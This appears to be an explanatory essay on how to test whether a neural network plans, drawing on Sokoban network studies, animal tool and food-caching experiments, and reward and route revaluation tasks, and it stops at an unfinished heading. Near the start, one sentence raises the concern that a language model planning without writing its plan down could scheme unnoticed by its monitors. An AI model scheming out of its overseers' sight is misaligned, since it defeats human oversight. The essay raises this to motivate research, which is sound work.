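# What evidence should convince us that a neural network is planning

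## Deciding what would count as planning

Planning means forming possible courses of action, predicting and evaluating their consequences, and choosing an action based on that evaluation. People do it when they decide between two job offers, and chess programs have done it for decades. It is harder to tell whether an artificial neural network is planning, because its procedure for picking actions comes from training rather than a programmer and is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. A network that solves a difficult puzzle may have predicted where its possible moves lead, or it may have learned habits good enough to solve the puzzle without predicting anything, and its behavior can look the same in either case.

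Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that a planner can find good actions in situations it has never met, while a learner that relies on past rewards first needs experience of the same or similar situations. Anyone predicting what a network will do in a new situation therefore needs to know which of the two it is. Another concern is that a language model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

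### Networks, activations and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the units compute along the way are the activations. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed during a forward pass, so anything the network computes about a particular input must appear in its activations. Recurrent networks also carry activations over from one step to the next and can run the same layers several times before they act.

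In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is called the policy. Many of these networks also output a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. Training is model-free when the designers don't give the agent an explicit model of its environment, meaning a separate component that computes what would follow from a given action.

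Language models first learn a different task, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They write by predicting one token, adding it to the text and running again. Developers usually then train them further, often by reward. Neither kind of training rewards planning itself, but planning is one of several ways to predict text well or earn reward.

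### A working definition

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) needed a definition of planning that they could apply to a model-free network. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

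The first condition excludes agents that merely respond. The second excludes an agent that, for example, produces a route and follows it without checking where it leads. The third excludes a network that forecasts its own behaviour if the forecasts don't affect what it does, just as a speedometer doesn't affect how fast the car moves.

Under the older, stricter definition in reinforcement learning, an agent planned if it consulted an explicit world model to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. The standard example is the game-playing program MuZero, which combines a learned model of its environment with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that estimates the worth of an action by averaging the results of many simulated continuations. Under this definition, we can tell whether an agent plans by reading its design, but a model-free network can't count as planning,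 whatever happens in its activations. Bush and colleagues keep the rest of the definition but allow the agent to predict consequences by any means.

That change is sensible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a Sokoban network of the same design and found that some of them encode the change in position that each move produces. The network had therefore learned part of a world model that nobody had built in. But with this change, we can no longer tell from a network's design whether it predicts consequences. We have to infer that from experiments, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what would justify the inference.

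Definitions from other fields are similar to this one but not identical. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, define it as choosing one or more actions according to "the desirability of their outcomes". Bush and colleagues consider that very similar to their own account. The phrase alone is looser, however, because it arguably also covers a rat that turns left because turning left was rewarded before, and that rat need not predict anything when it chooses. Kuperwajs and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring mental simulation of future consequences. They also say that the planner selects the option with the highest expected value, which seems too strict, since someone who plans badly is still planning.

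None of these definitions requires the predictions to come in a particular order, which is an advantage because planning may not be serial. Mattar and Lengyel find that brain recordings agree best with planning that is focused, limited in depth and serial. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes the serial view, in which the neural population represents one action at a time, as the dominant one. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* presents a competing model, which represents successive moments in different subspaces of neural activity and stores the map of the environment in the connections between each moment and the next. In this model, all the steps of a route can form together. A test that detects only step-by-step planning would miss such a planner, and might also miss the Sokoban network, which appears to extend several partial routes in parallel.

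### Claims of different strength

People who agree that a network "plans" may be making different claims. One kind of Sokoban puzzle, which Bush and colleagues designed, is enough to distinguish these claims. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a reward of 1, but it also permanently blocks the corridor, which forfeits the reward of 10 for finishing the puzzle. To finish, the agent has to push the first box out of the way and enter the corridor.

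| Claim | What happens in the network | In the corridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of a future event | Activations carry information about something that will happen later | Activations carry the information that the agent will enter the corridor |
| Look-ahead | Information about later moves helps to select the present move | The later walk into the corridor affects the choice of the first push |
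| Search | The network generates several courses of action and compares their predicted results | The network predicts what follows from each push and takes the better one |
| Revision | The network changes a plan because it predicts that the plan will fail | A plan that starts with the direct push gives way once the prediction includes the blocked corridor |

The claim in the top row is much weaker than it sounds. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. This model doesn't plan, because it needs only the current number and a rule for adding two. Yet a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations, could probably be trained to predict the model's outputs many steps ahead. The probe may even be computing the later numbers itself. If it predicts "10" from the activations when the model writes "4", it may simply have learned which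 number comes three places after 4.

Look-ahead requires that the represented future affect the present choice, but not that the model consider alternatives. Some of the most careful work on language models uses this standard. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say a model plans when it selects a later token in advance and generates the tokens in between to lead up to it, and improvises when it goes one token at a time. Hanna and Ameisen likewise require an early representation both to cause the later word and to shape the words before it. These causal standards are demanding, and many studies that only decode future words do not meet them. Still, a model could meet them with a single target word that it never compared with another and whose consequences it never assessed. Under the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, researchers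 would still need to show evaluation.

Planning does not require exhaustive search, which is rarely practical. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences. Four options at each of twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion. Comparing two courses of action is enough, but a researcher needs evidence that the network represented the option it did not take and rejected it at least partly because of its predicted result.

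Revision is in the bottom row of the table, but a network can revise a plan without searching among alternatives. It might hold a single plan, detect a fault in it and patch it. Another network might compare two plans once and never go back to them. Revision is valuable mainly as evidence, because the network has to register the blocked corridor before it can change the route in response. But activations also shift during a computation for other reasons, as when a rough first guess settles into a better one, so a change counts as revision only if it depends on the predicted failure.

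A checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has separate entries for several of these claims: representing future consequences, predicting several steps rather than only the next action, refining a plan over successive rounds of computation, revising an infeasible or inferior route, and extending partial plans in parallel. Other entries are specific to how one Sokoban network plans, including which layers hold the plan and how it grows forward from boxes and backward from targets. A different network could plan without any of these specific features.

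### When the planning happens

When an agent makes the right push, it may be relying on predictions it made long before. Researchers distinguish decision-time planning, in which the agent predicts consequences while it is choosing, from background planning, in which it uses a world model during training to improve its policy or values and later acts on those alone. Bush and colleagues explicitly exclude background planning from their definition.

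*Exploring replay* describes how the background kind could work in a theory by Mattar and Daw. The agent replays an experience and uses its model of the environment to update the stored value of one action in one state. In the usual notation the update moves that value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of taking action a′ there, and γ is a number, usually below one, that makes later rewards count for less. After enough updates the agent can look up the values and take the highest. Prediction went into those numbers, but the choice itself involves none.

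*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* shows what such an agent loses, using a simulation of prey escaping from a predator. The researchers ran a planning algorithm at its maximum setting of 5,000 simulated states, kept the routes on which the prey survived, and gave them to a second controller as habits. That controller picks a route with a probability proportional to the reward that route earned in the past, then follows it to the end wherever the predator goes. The prey does no planning while following the route, even though a planner devised every step.

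To count as decision-time planning, a simulation has to affect the choice the agent is now making. Finding simulated futures inside a brain or a network is not enough to show this. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes the animal has never taken. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reviews experiments in which these sequences predict where a rat goes next. It also describes one in which the sequences were unrelated to the next choice and represented places that had held a reward earlier or that the animal had not visited recently. Such activity may instead train the animal for later occasions.

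An agent can also combine planning with habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which the agent searches ahead to a certain depth and uses stored values for everything beyond it. The right conclusion about a network may be that it plans three moves ahead and relies on habit after that.

Any claim about planning in a language model must also specify whether it concerns the network alone or the network together with the software around it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two uses of training by reward. In one, the model proposes actions and a separate search algorithm, guided by a learned function, evaluates where they lead. In the other, reward refines the model's own policy for generating plans. A system of the first kind plans by design, but the network inside it may only suggest moves.

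### Rival explanations

Several simpler mechanisms would also produce the correct push at the entrance to the corridor, and a test of planning is useful only to the extent that it rules them out.

The simplest alternative to planning is a memorised solution. If the same puzzle occurred in training, the network may be reproducing the moves. Testing on new puzzles rules this out. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, the human participants never saw the same map twice, which also makes methods that depend on a long period of learning unlikely. That argument does not transfer easily to networks, because their training can be long. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 900,000 Sokoban levels, for 250 million steps of play.

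That is enough practice to learn a reactive policy, a mapping from the present situation to an action with no prediction of consequences. Such a policy can generalise, since a rule like "never push a box into a corridor mouth while another box is still inside" works on puzzles the network has never seen. So the trained network's 97.3% success rate on new levels rules out memorisation but not a reactive policy. This is probably the hardest alternative to planning to exclude, because there is no limit to how elaborate the rules may be. To exclude it, the tester has to find cases in which the reactive rule and the predicted consequence favour different actions.

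Cached values are stored estimates, learned from experience, of how good each action is. An agent that relies on them takes the action with the highest estimate, so it can look as if it is comparing alternatives. But it has no information about why an action is good. If the reward at the end of the corridor disappears, the estimate for the first push stays high until new experience lowers it.

Stored predictions of where actions lead are a subtler case, which researchers call the successor representation. For every pair of states the agent stores a number M(s, s′), the amount of time it can expect to spend in s′ after starting from s, with distant visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

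V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all the states s′. When a reward changes and the agent learns of it, the new R alters every value at once, just as it would for a planner. When somebody blocks a route, M is out of date and the values are wrong. An agent of this kind therefore passes some tests that expose cached values.

Tests for planning can produce both false positives and false negatives. Kuperwajs and colleagues report arguments that behaviour that looked like planning in a widely used laboratory task could come from sophisticated model-free learning. They also report the reverse argument, that apparently model-free behaviour may be planning based on false assumptions about the task. A network that fails a test may likewise be planning with a poor model of its world.

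The remaining rival explanation for evidence from activations is that the future event may be merely predictable. The even numbers are the pure case, but milder cases are common in ordinary environments. For example, an agent halfway down a narrow corridor has few places to go, so anyone who can see the board can predict its next moves. Decoding those moves from the network may show only that the network has encoded the board. Bush and colleagues therefore compare their probes with others that receive only the board. If the probes on the activations do much better, the network has probably computed something about the future beyond encoding the board. Finding out whether it uses that information to choose its moves requires changing the activations.

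## Learning from the dispute over planning in animals

Researchers who study planning in animals have mostly had only behaviour to go on. Except in studies that recorded from rats' brains, they saw what an ape or a bird chose and had to infer whether it had predicted anything before choosing. After more than two decades they still disagree, but they have learned in some detail how an animal without foresight can pass a test of foresight, and at least one of their later experiments is much harder to pass that way.

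### Needs not yet felt

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans act to meet a need they do not yet feel. Under this hypothesis, other animals store food or travel towards it by instinct or because they are hungry at the time. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis made similar claims in the 1990s and have since criticised many reports of planning in animals.

The hypothesis is about motivation, so it could be false even if no animal plans. Evolution might have given some species a habit that happens to serve future needs. It is also possible to plan for a need already felt, as when a hungry person works out the quickest way to a restaurant. Experimenters still had a good reason to care about the hypothesis, because an animal that prepares for a need it does not feel cannot simply be following its present appetite.

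The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a different standard, the spoon test, based on an Estonian tale. A girl dreams of a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, an animal passes if it gets a tool in one place and prepares it for use in another, for a specific future need and without relying on cues in front of it. *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* describes a version for children. They see a locked box in one room and later, in another room, pick one of several items to take back. Four-year-olds pick the key, but three-year-olds do not.

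### Apes and ravens that keep tools

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a spoon test to five bonobos and five orangutans. They first taught the apes to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. As Lind (2018) describes in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, the experimenters then blocked access to the apparatus and let the ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects. They moved the ape to a waiting room, removed any objects it had left behind, and let it return an hour later. An ape that had taken the right tool and brought it back could then use it.

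Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that an orangutan named Dokana succeeded on 15 of 16 attempts. When the experimenters extended the wait to 14 hours, a bonobo named Kuno succeeded on 8 of 12. An ape choosing blindly among four objects would do at least as well as Kuno about 3 times in 1,000, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. In a third experiment, the apes still succeeded when the tool was a hook, the reward was juice, and they could not see the apparatus while choosing. The experimenters used juice to check that the apes had not taken the tool merely because they were hungry.

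A fourth experiment controlled for learned association. Apes new to the tests were rewarded if they brought the right tool back, but had no apparatus to use it on. If a link between tool and reward were enough, they should have learned to bring it. By Lind's count they did so on 2 of 16 occasions, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the other apes had kept their tools for future use. Lind objects that a learner without foresight would also do badly here. The apes in the third experiment got their reward by using the hook, which would make the hook valuable to them. In the fourth, a long delay separated picking up the tool from the reward, and the apes did not use the tool in between in any way that linked the two.

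Suddendorf, Corballis and a colleague had already complained in 2009 that the ape studies lacked adequate controls for simple association, and Davies and Clayton (2024) repeat the criticism in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* Only the useful tool had led to food in training. An ape might therefore take it because it had become valuable, just as a person might pick up a coin without planning a particular purchase.

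Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran a similar test on ravens, which could get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus or by handing a bottle cap to a person. The birds had at least 8 practice trials with the stone and 35 with the cap. They also had five minutes with the distractor objects, which never produced food. In the tests, they chose among the useful object and three distractors, then waited 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use their choice. Some tests added a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than chance, nearly always in the final tests, and rarely took the small reward. Kabadayi and Osvath interpreted these results as evidence of flexible planning and self-control.

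Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf disputed that reading the same year. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) explains two of the concerns. One is again that the ravens may simply have come to value the useful object more than the rest. The other is that the ravens didn't need to consider which future event was coming, because each task always led to the same one. Osvath and Kabadayi replied by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures "outside one's current sensory scope" in a domain where the animal has no inborn disposition to behave that way. This definition is weak because it doesn't specify how the animal decides.

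An experiment on children gave the value objection some support. Boeckle and colleagues report that Dickerson, Ainge and Seed (2018) showed children a problem and then offered them two high-value objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they clearly remembered the problem. Four-year-olds pass the usual version of the test, so some of them may be passing it by choosing the most valuable object.

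### A learner without foresight takes the tests

Lind turned the objection into a computer program and ran it through the ape and raven experiments. The program stores two kinds of number. One, written v(S→B), is the estimated value of doing behaviour B when stimulus S is present. The other, w(S), is the learned value of meeting S at all. Suppose the learner meets S, does B and then meets S′. The two numbers change as follows:

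change in v(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α sets the speed of learning. Both v and w are cached values, with no record of what leads to what.

The term w(S′) allows value to spread backwards from food to whatever came before it, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the large food reward to 6. If w starts at zero, and we ignore the small penalty Lind attached to each action, the apparatus is worth 1.2 after the first success with it, 2.16 after the second and about 5.4 after the tenth. Picking up the tool earns no food, but it leads to the apparatus, so its value rises towards that of the apparatus. The value of taking a distractor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.33 after five unrewarded encounters.

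The learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(βv), where β controls how strongly it favours higher values. Lind set β to 1. If taking the tool has a value of 5 and taking each of three distractors has a value of 0.33, the learner takes the tool about 97% of the time. If a small reward worth 2 were added to the choice, the learner would take it on only about 5% of trials. The learner usually picks the option with the highest stored value, which looks like self-control from the outside.

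Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through each experiment, with the same settings throughout. The simulated subjects chose the useful objects well above chance and reproduced several finer patterns in the animals' results. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because they had more practice and had learned beforehand that the distractors were worthless. The simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse when the hook replaced the tube. The simulated ravens' scores dipped when the small reward first appeared and were almost perfect in the last test, which had no wait. Long waits, even overnight, made little difference because stored values last.

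Lind also ran a simpler version without w, in which only immediate rewards change the value of a behaviour. It failed both studies. It never learned to prefer the tool, since picking up a tool brings no immediate food, and it increasingly took the small reward. The full model's success therefore depended on conditioned reinforcement.

The simulation shows that stored values could be enough to produce these results, but not that apes and ravens rely on them. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule this out. The model scored lower than the real ravens on the stone task and matched the fourth ape experiment least well. Lind had to assume how many times the ravens had handled the distractors and what value the animals placed on each object at the start. More seriously, Lind took everyday skills for granted in the model, including holding objects and moving between rooms. The simulated sequence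 goes straight from taking the tube to meeting the apparatus, so it leaves out half of what the apes achieved, which was bringing the tube back from the waiting room.

*Great apes can defer exchange*, which reports a replication whose results differed from those of the original study, argues that future-directed behaviour of this kind is hard to explain as mere learning of key stimuli. Lind's results weaken that argument for these two experiments, because a fairly simple learning program produced most of the behaviour. They also show the problem with Osvath and Kabadayi's definition, which the program meets without planning, since, as Lind says, it cannot simulate different outcomes.

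However, one of Lind's supporting arguments is misleading. He points out that associative learning programs have beaten people at Go and chess, but those programs combined what they had learned with tree search, so they worked out where moves led before choosing one. Their victories therefore provide little evidence about what stored values can achieve without search.

### Crows choosing among useful tools

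An animal that picks a tool only because the tool is valuable should make mistakes when several tools are valuable and the right one changes from trial to trial. Suddendorf and colleagues suggested a test of this kind in 2009, and Boeckle and colleagues later ran one on New Caledonian crows. Their team included Suddendorf and Taylor, who had criticised the raven study, and Nicola Clayton, whose experiments had supported the view that jays plan. They registered the method in advance.

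The crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to release food from a collapsible platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events that always involved the tube. A crow looked at the baited tube for one minute, then moved to a neighbouring compartment, out of sight of the tube. Five minutes later it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could take its choice to the tube. On some trials the tube held meat, which crows prefer, and the best choice was the stick. On others the tube held only apple and one of the five objects was meat, so the best choice was to eat the meat. To choose well, the crow had to pay attention to what it had seen in the tube.

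In the test, the crow instead saw the platform and the dispenser on alternate trials, and had to choose the stone for the platform and the hook for the dispenser. It had never gone through the sequence with either apparatus. The stick had earned the most food in the preceding training, so a crow that chose by past reward would take the stick every time and score 0 out of 10. Guessing among the five objects would score 2 on average. One crow scored 9, two scored 7 and one scored 3. The birds did not improve over the test trials, so they were probably not learning the answers during the test.

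None of the crows took the apple or the ball, and they may have learned in training to ignore both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options, and the same three crows still beat chance. But the sample is very small. Of the nine birds that began the study, three failed to master the tools and two more never learned the sequence, so the result concerns only what some crows can do.

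The experiment makes it hard to believe that those three crows chose tools by their fixed value, but it doesn't rule out a subtler explanation. The crows had practised each tool with its apparatus, so seeing the platform might have reminded them of the stone, and the memory might have lasted five minutes. A crow could then follow the rule "platform seen, take stone" without predicting that the door would open. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude associative learning, but think it unlikely, partly because of the delays and partly because the sequence training used a different apparatus. As a further control, they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that predicts what will happen should then take the apple, while a crow following the rule should still take the stone. This would be a strong test, but the original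 study did not include it. De Mahy and co-authors also criticised the experiment, and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021).

### Jays storing food

Birds that store food pose a different problem, because they prepare for the future by nature. Lind's model does not cover them because it does not include hunger or other changing motives. He also suspects that these birds depend partly on inherited specialisations.

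Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether western scrub-jays store food where they expect to be hungry. For six days each bird spent its mornings in one of two compartments. One provided food during the first two hours and the other did not. Food was plentiful for the rest of the day. In this phase the researchers provided only powdered food, which the birds could not store, so they could not learn from the results of storing it. On the sixth evening the jays received whole food items for the first and only time and could store them in either compartment. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without morning food and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02).

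A jay might do this simply because it puts food in places where it has been hungry. So in a second experiment, both compartments provided breakfast, but each had a different food. In each compartment, the jays stored more of the food it had lacked. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a rival explanation from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth that covers both results. Under this explanation, which the paper calls compensatory caching, jays may tend to spread each kind of food evenly, and so store it where they have found less of it before. This would protect them against a thief that raids only one kind, and it requires them to remember where food has been but not to anticipate where it will be.

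Correia and colleagues (2007) tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis directly. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food loses its appetite for that food but not for others. The researchers used this effect to make the jays want one food when storing and another when recovering. The jays reportedly favoured the food they would lack later, even when they had little appetite for it at the time of storing. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis disputed this result, arguing that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

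Another explanation accepts the result. The jays stored food several times and recovered it in between. On recovering a food it now wanted, a jay might remember having stored it, associate that action with the good outcome and do the same next time. This requires a good memory but no foresight. It cannot explain Raby's experiments, in which the birds stored food only once, but compensatory caching can. Together, the two explanations account for all the jay results published up to then. Both are plausible for a bird that depends on stored food, so they should be tested, even if some readers find a single planning ability simpler than two separate mechanisms.

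Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish planning from compensatory caching in Eurasian jays. They rotated three compartments on a three-day cycle, and alternately provided and withheld food on a two-day cycle. After nine days, a bird that expected the pattern to continue should store food in different places from a bird that was evening out past shortages. The table gives the arrangement for birds that found food on the first day.

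| Compartment | What the bird found on its three visits | Next visit, if the pattern continued | A planner | A compensatory cacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Food, nothing, food | Day 10, no food | Stores food here | Stores less here |
| B | Nothing, food, nothing | Day 11, food | Stores less here | Stores food here |
| C | Food, nothing, food | Day 12, no food | Stores food here if it looks three days ahead | Stores less here |

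As a group, the six jays that completed this experiment followed neither pattern. Three stored food more or less as a compensatory cacher would. The other three spread it almost evenly across the three compartments. One of these birds stored 8, 7 and 7 items, and another stored 9, 8 and 8. The researchers compared several statistical models of the birds' choices, and the one in which the compartment made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. An earlier experiment with two kinds of food had also favoured a model in which the compartment did not matter, although one bird stored food as a planner would.

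This is weak evidence against planning in jays generally. Each bird had one test trial per experiment, and each visit lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's study. Amodio and colleagues say that their design could have missed all but very large effects. The pattern was also harder to learn than the one in Raby's study, where the compartments never changed. But if jays recall what they found, where and when, and use it to predict the next visit, they should be able to handle a case like this. If they can't, supporters of that claim need to say how much a jay can keep track of.

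Other attempts have given mixed results. Davies and Clayton report that Canada jays did not store food for mornings when they would get no breakfast. Squirrel monkeys succeeded in tests of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* found that the birds stored as much food when they would get it back after 49 hours as when they would get it back after one. They may have had no preference between the delays, or they may not have represented the delay at all, which would count against the claim that jays store food for a particular morning.

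### Designing a test that a non-planner fails

Specialists still draw different conclusions from this evidence. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, considers the jay, ape and raven results inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Davies and Clayton call the evidence for planning highly controversial and say the strongest evidence comes from crows and their relatives. Clayton helped run the crow study, but the ranking seems right because that study is the only tool experiment described here in which choosing by past value would have given the wrong answer on every trial.

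The earlier studies were hard to interpret largely because of what the animals had already learned. In Lind's simulation, the number of practice trials and a few minutes with worthless objects were enough to explain why ravens outscored apes. An experimenter therefore has to know, and preferably control, which objects and actions have led to reward and how often, as Raby did with powdered food. The apes and ravens could also learn during the test, because they usually received food for correct choices, which kept the value of the right object high from trial to trial. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as experimenters do when they change the value of a reward for rats.

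An experiment should offer several options that have all been useful before, and the right choice should depend on something the subject has learned about the coming event. If only one object has ever been useful, a planner and a subject that just picks what it has learned to value will both choose it, however many trials are run and however long the wait.

The test should also be new, to rule out memorised solutions, but not too unfamiliar. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, point out that failing a task shows that an animal lacks an ability only if the animal would have used that ability in the task. Gibbons seemed worse than other apes at pulling in food with a stick until researchers put the objects at shoulder height. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up off the ground. The two-day cycle in the Eurasian jay study may have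 been similarly unfamiliar to birds that live on acorns. The crow experiment handled this well by combining familiar tools and a familiar sequence in a way that was new to the birds.

Finally, the experimenter should work out beforehand what a subject without foresight would do. Comparing scores with chance rules out only guessing, which was never the main alternative to planning. Amodio and colleagues predicted where jays would store food under each account, so they could tell that their results as a whole supported neither. The alternative explanation also has to be strong. Lind complains that researchers who control for associative learning commonly consider only its simplest forms. Without conditioned reinforcement, his own model failed the ape and raven tests completely. Someone who had compared the animals with only that version would have been right to reject it, but would still have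 had no good reason to conclude that the animals were planning.

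## Testing choices after a reward or a route has changed

The crow experiment was hard to pass without foresight because choosing by past reward gave the wrong tool on every trial. Decades earlier, psychologists had found a more general way to make past reward favor the wrong choice. They let an animal learn a task, change a reward or a route while the animal is away from the starting point, and record its first choice when it returns. The old choice has earned more reward in the past, but a different one now leads to a better outcome. The animal hasn't practiced the choice since the change, so it can adjust only by combining what it has learned about the change with what it already knew about where its actions lead.

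### Mazes and spoiled food

The design goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes. Rats that had explored an empty maze quickly found the shortest way to food once experimenters put some there. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout before they had anything to gain from it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, divide Tolman's tasks into those that change a reward, as latent learning does, and those that change a route, as when a barrier blocks the usual path. They stress that a planner and an agent with cached values differ in more than how fast they adapt, because the planner can choose correctly on its first attempt, while the other agent generally has to travel from the start to the changed place before its choice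 can improve.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, made a reward worse instead of adding one. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made one group ill after eating the food it had worked for, and a control group ill after eating the other food, so that each group developed an aversion to the food that preceded its illness. In a later test, when pressing the lever produced no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

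The rats in the control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Pressing the lever no longer produced food, so the rats couldn't have learned to stop by pressing it and tasting the spoiled food.

Rats trained to press a lever for a reward become less sensitive to changes in the reward as training goes on, and their pressing turns into a habit. This matters when testing networks, which usually train for much longer than rats do.

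### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts at S and can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3, which holds a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4, which holds a reward of 1. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1). After enough practice, the agent goes to room 1 every time.

The tester can now swap either the rewards or the routes. In the reward swap, the tester puts the agent directly into room 3, where it finds a reward of 1, and then into room 4, where it finds a reward of 10. In the route swap, the rewards keep their original values, but the tester puts the agent into room 1, whose door now leads to room 4, and then into room 2, whose door now leads to room 3. The agent doesn't visit S during either swap. When it returns to S, the right choice is room 2 in both cases.

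Take first an agent with cached values. For each action a at S it stores a number Q(S, a), which it updates after taking the action and arriving in room s′:

Q(S, a) ← Q(S, a) + α [r + γV(s′) − Q(S, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the stored value of the room the agent has reached, and α is the learning rate. After practice, the number for entering room 1 is 10 and the number for entering room 2 is 1. Neither number can change until the agent acts at S again. After either swap, the agent therefore still compares 10 with 1, enters room 1 and gets a reward of 1.

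An agent with a successor representation relies instead on M, its stored predictions of the states it will visit. *Reward Bases* derives M in two steps. If r is the list of rewards in all the states and T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other one under the agent's present policy, the values of the states are the rewards now, plus those one step later, plus those two steps later, and so on:

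V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

In the example, the agent's stored predictions are that going to room 1 leads to one visit to room 3 and none to room 4, and that going to room 2 leads to one visit to room 4 and none to room 3. After the reward swap, room 1 is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and room 2 is worth 0 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10, so the agent chooses correctly. After the route swap, its predictions for the two actions at S are out of date. Room 1 still leads to room 3 in those predictions, so the agent values room 1 at 10 and makes the wrong choice.

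A planner stores only what each single step does, and works out the rest when it chooses:

Q(S, a) = R(S, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | S, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | S, a) is the probability of reaching s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the planner computes V(s′) by applying the same rule again from s′ and taking the best action there. After the reward swap it follows room 2 to room 4 and finds 10. After the route swap it follows room 2 to room 3 and finds 10.

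| What the agent relies on | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the reward swap | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the route swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1: wrong choice | 10 and 1: wrong choice |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10: right choice | 10 and 1: wrong choice |
| Planning | 1 and 10: right choice | 1 and 10: right choice |

An agent with only a successor representation can also fail when nothing but a reward changes. Suppose room 2 has a second door, which leads to room 5. Room 5 was empty during practice, so the agent learned not to use that door. The tester then shows the agent a reward of 20 in room 5. The agent's stored prediction is that going to room 2 leads to no visits to room 5, so the new reward adds 0 × 20 = 0 to the value of going to room 2, and the agent still goes to room 1. A planner would find the new reward. This variant is useful when a tester can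 move rewards but can't alter the routes.

People's results fall between the rows of the table. In experiments that included both kinds of swap, people changed their choice most often after a reward swap, less often after a route swap, and least often after no change. A mixture of planning and stored predictions would produce this pattern, and a network might well combine the two in the same way.

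### How far ahead, and when

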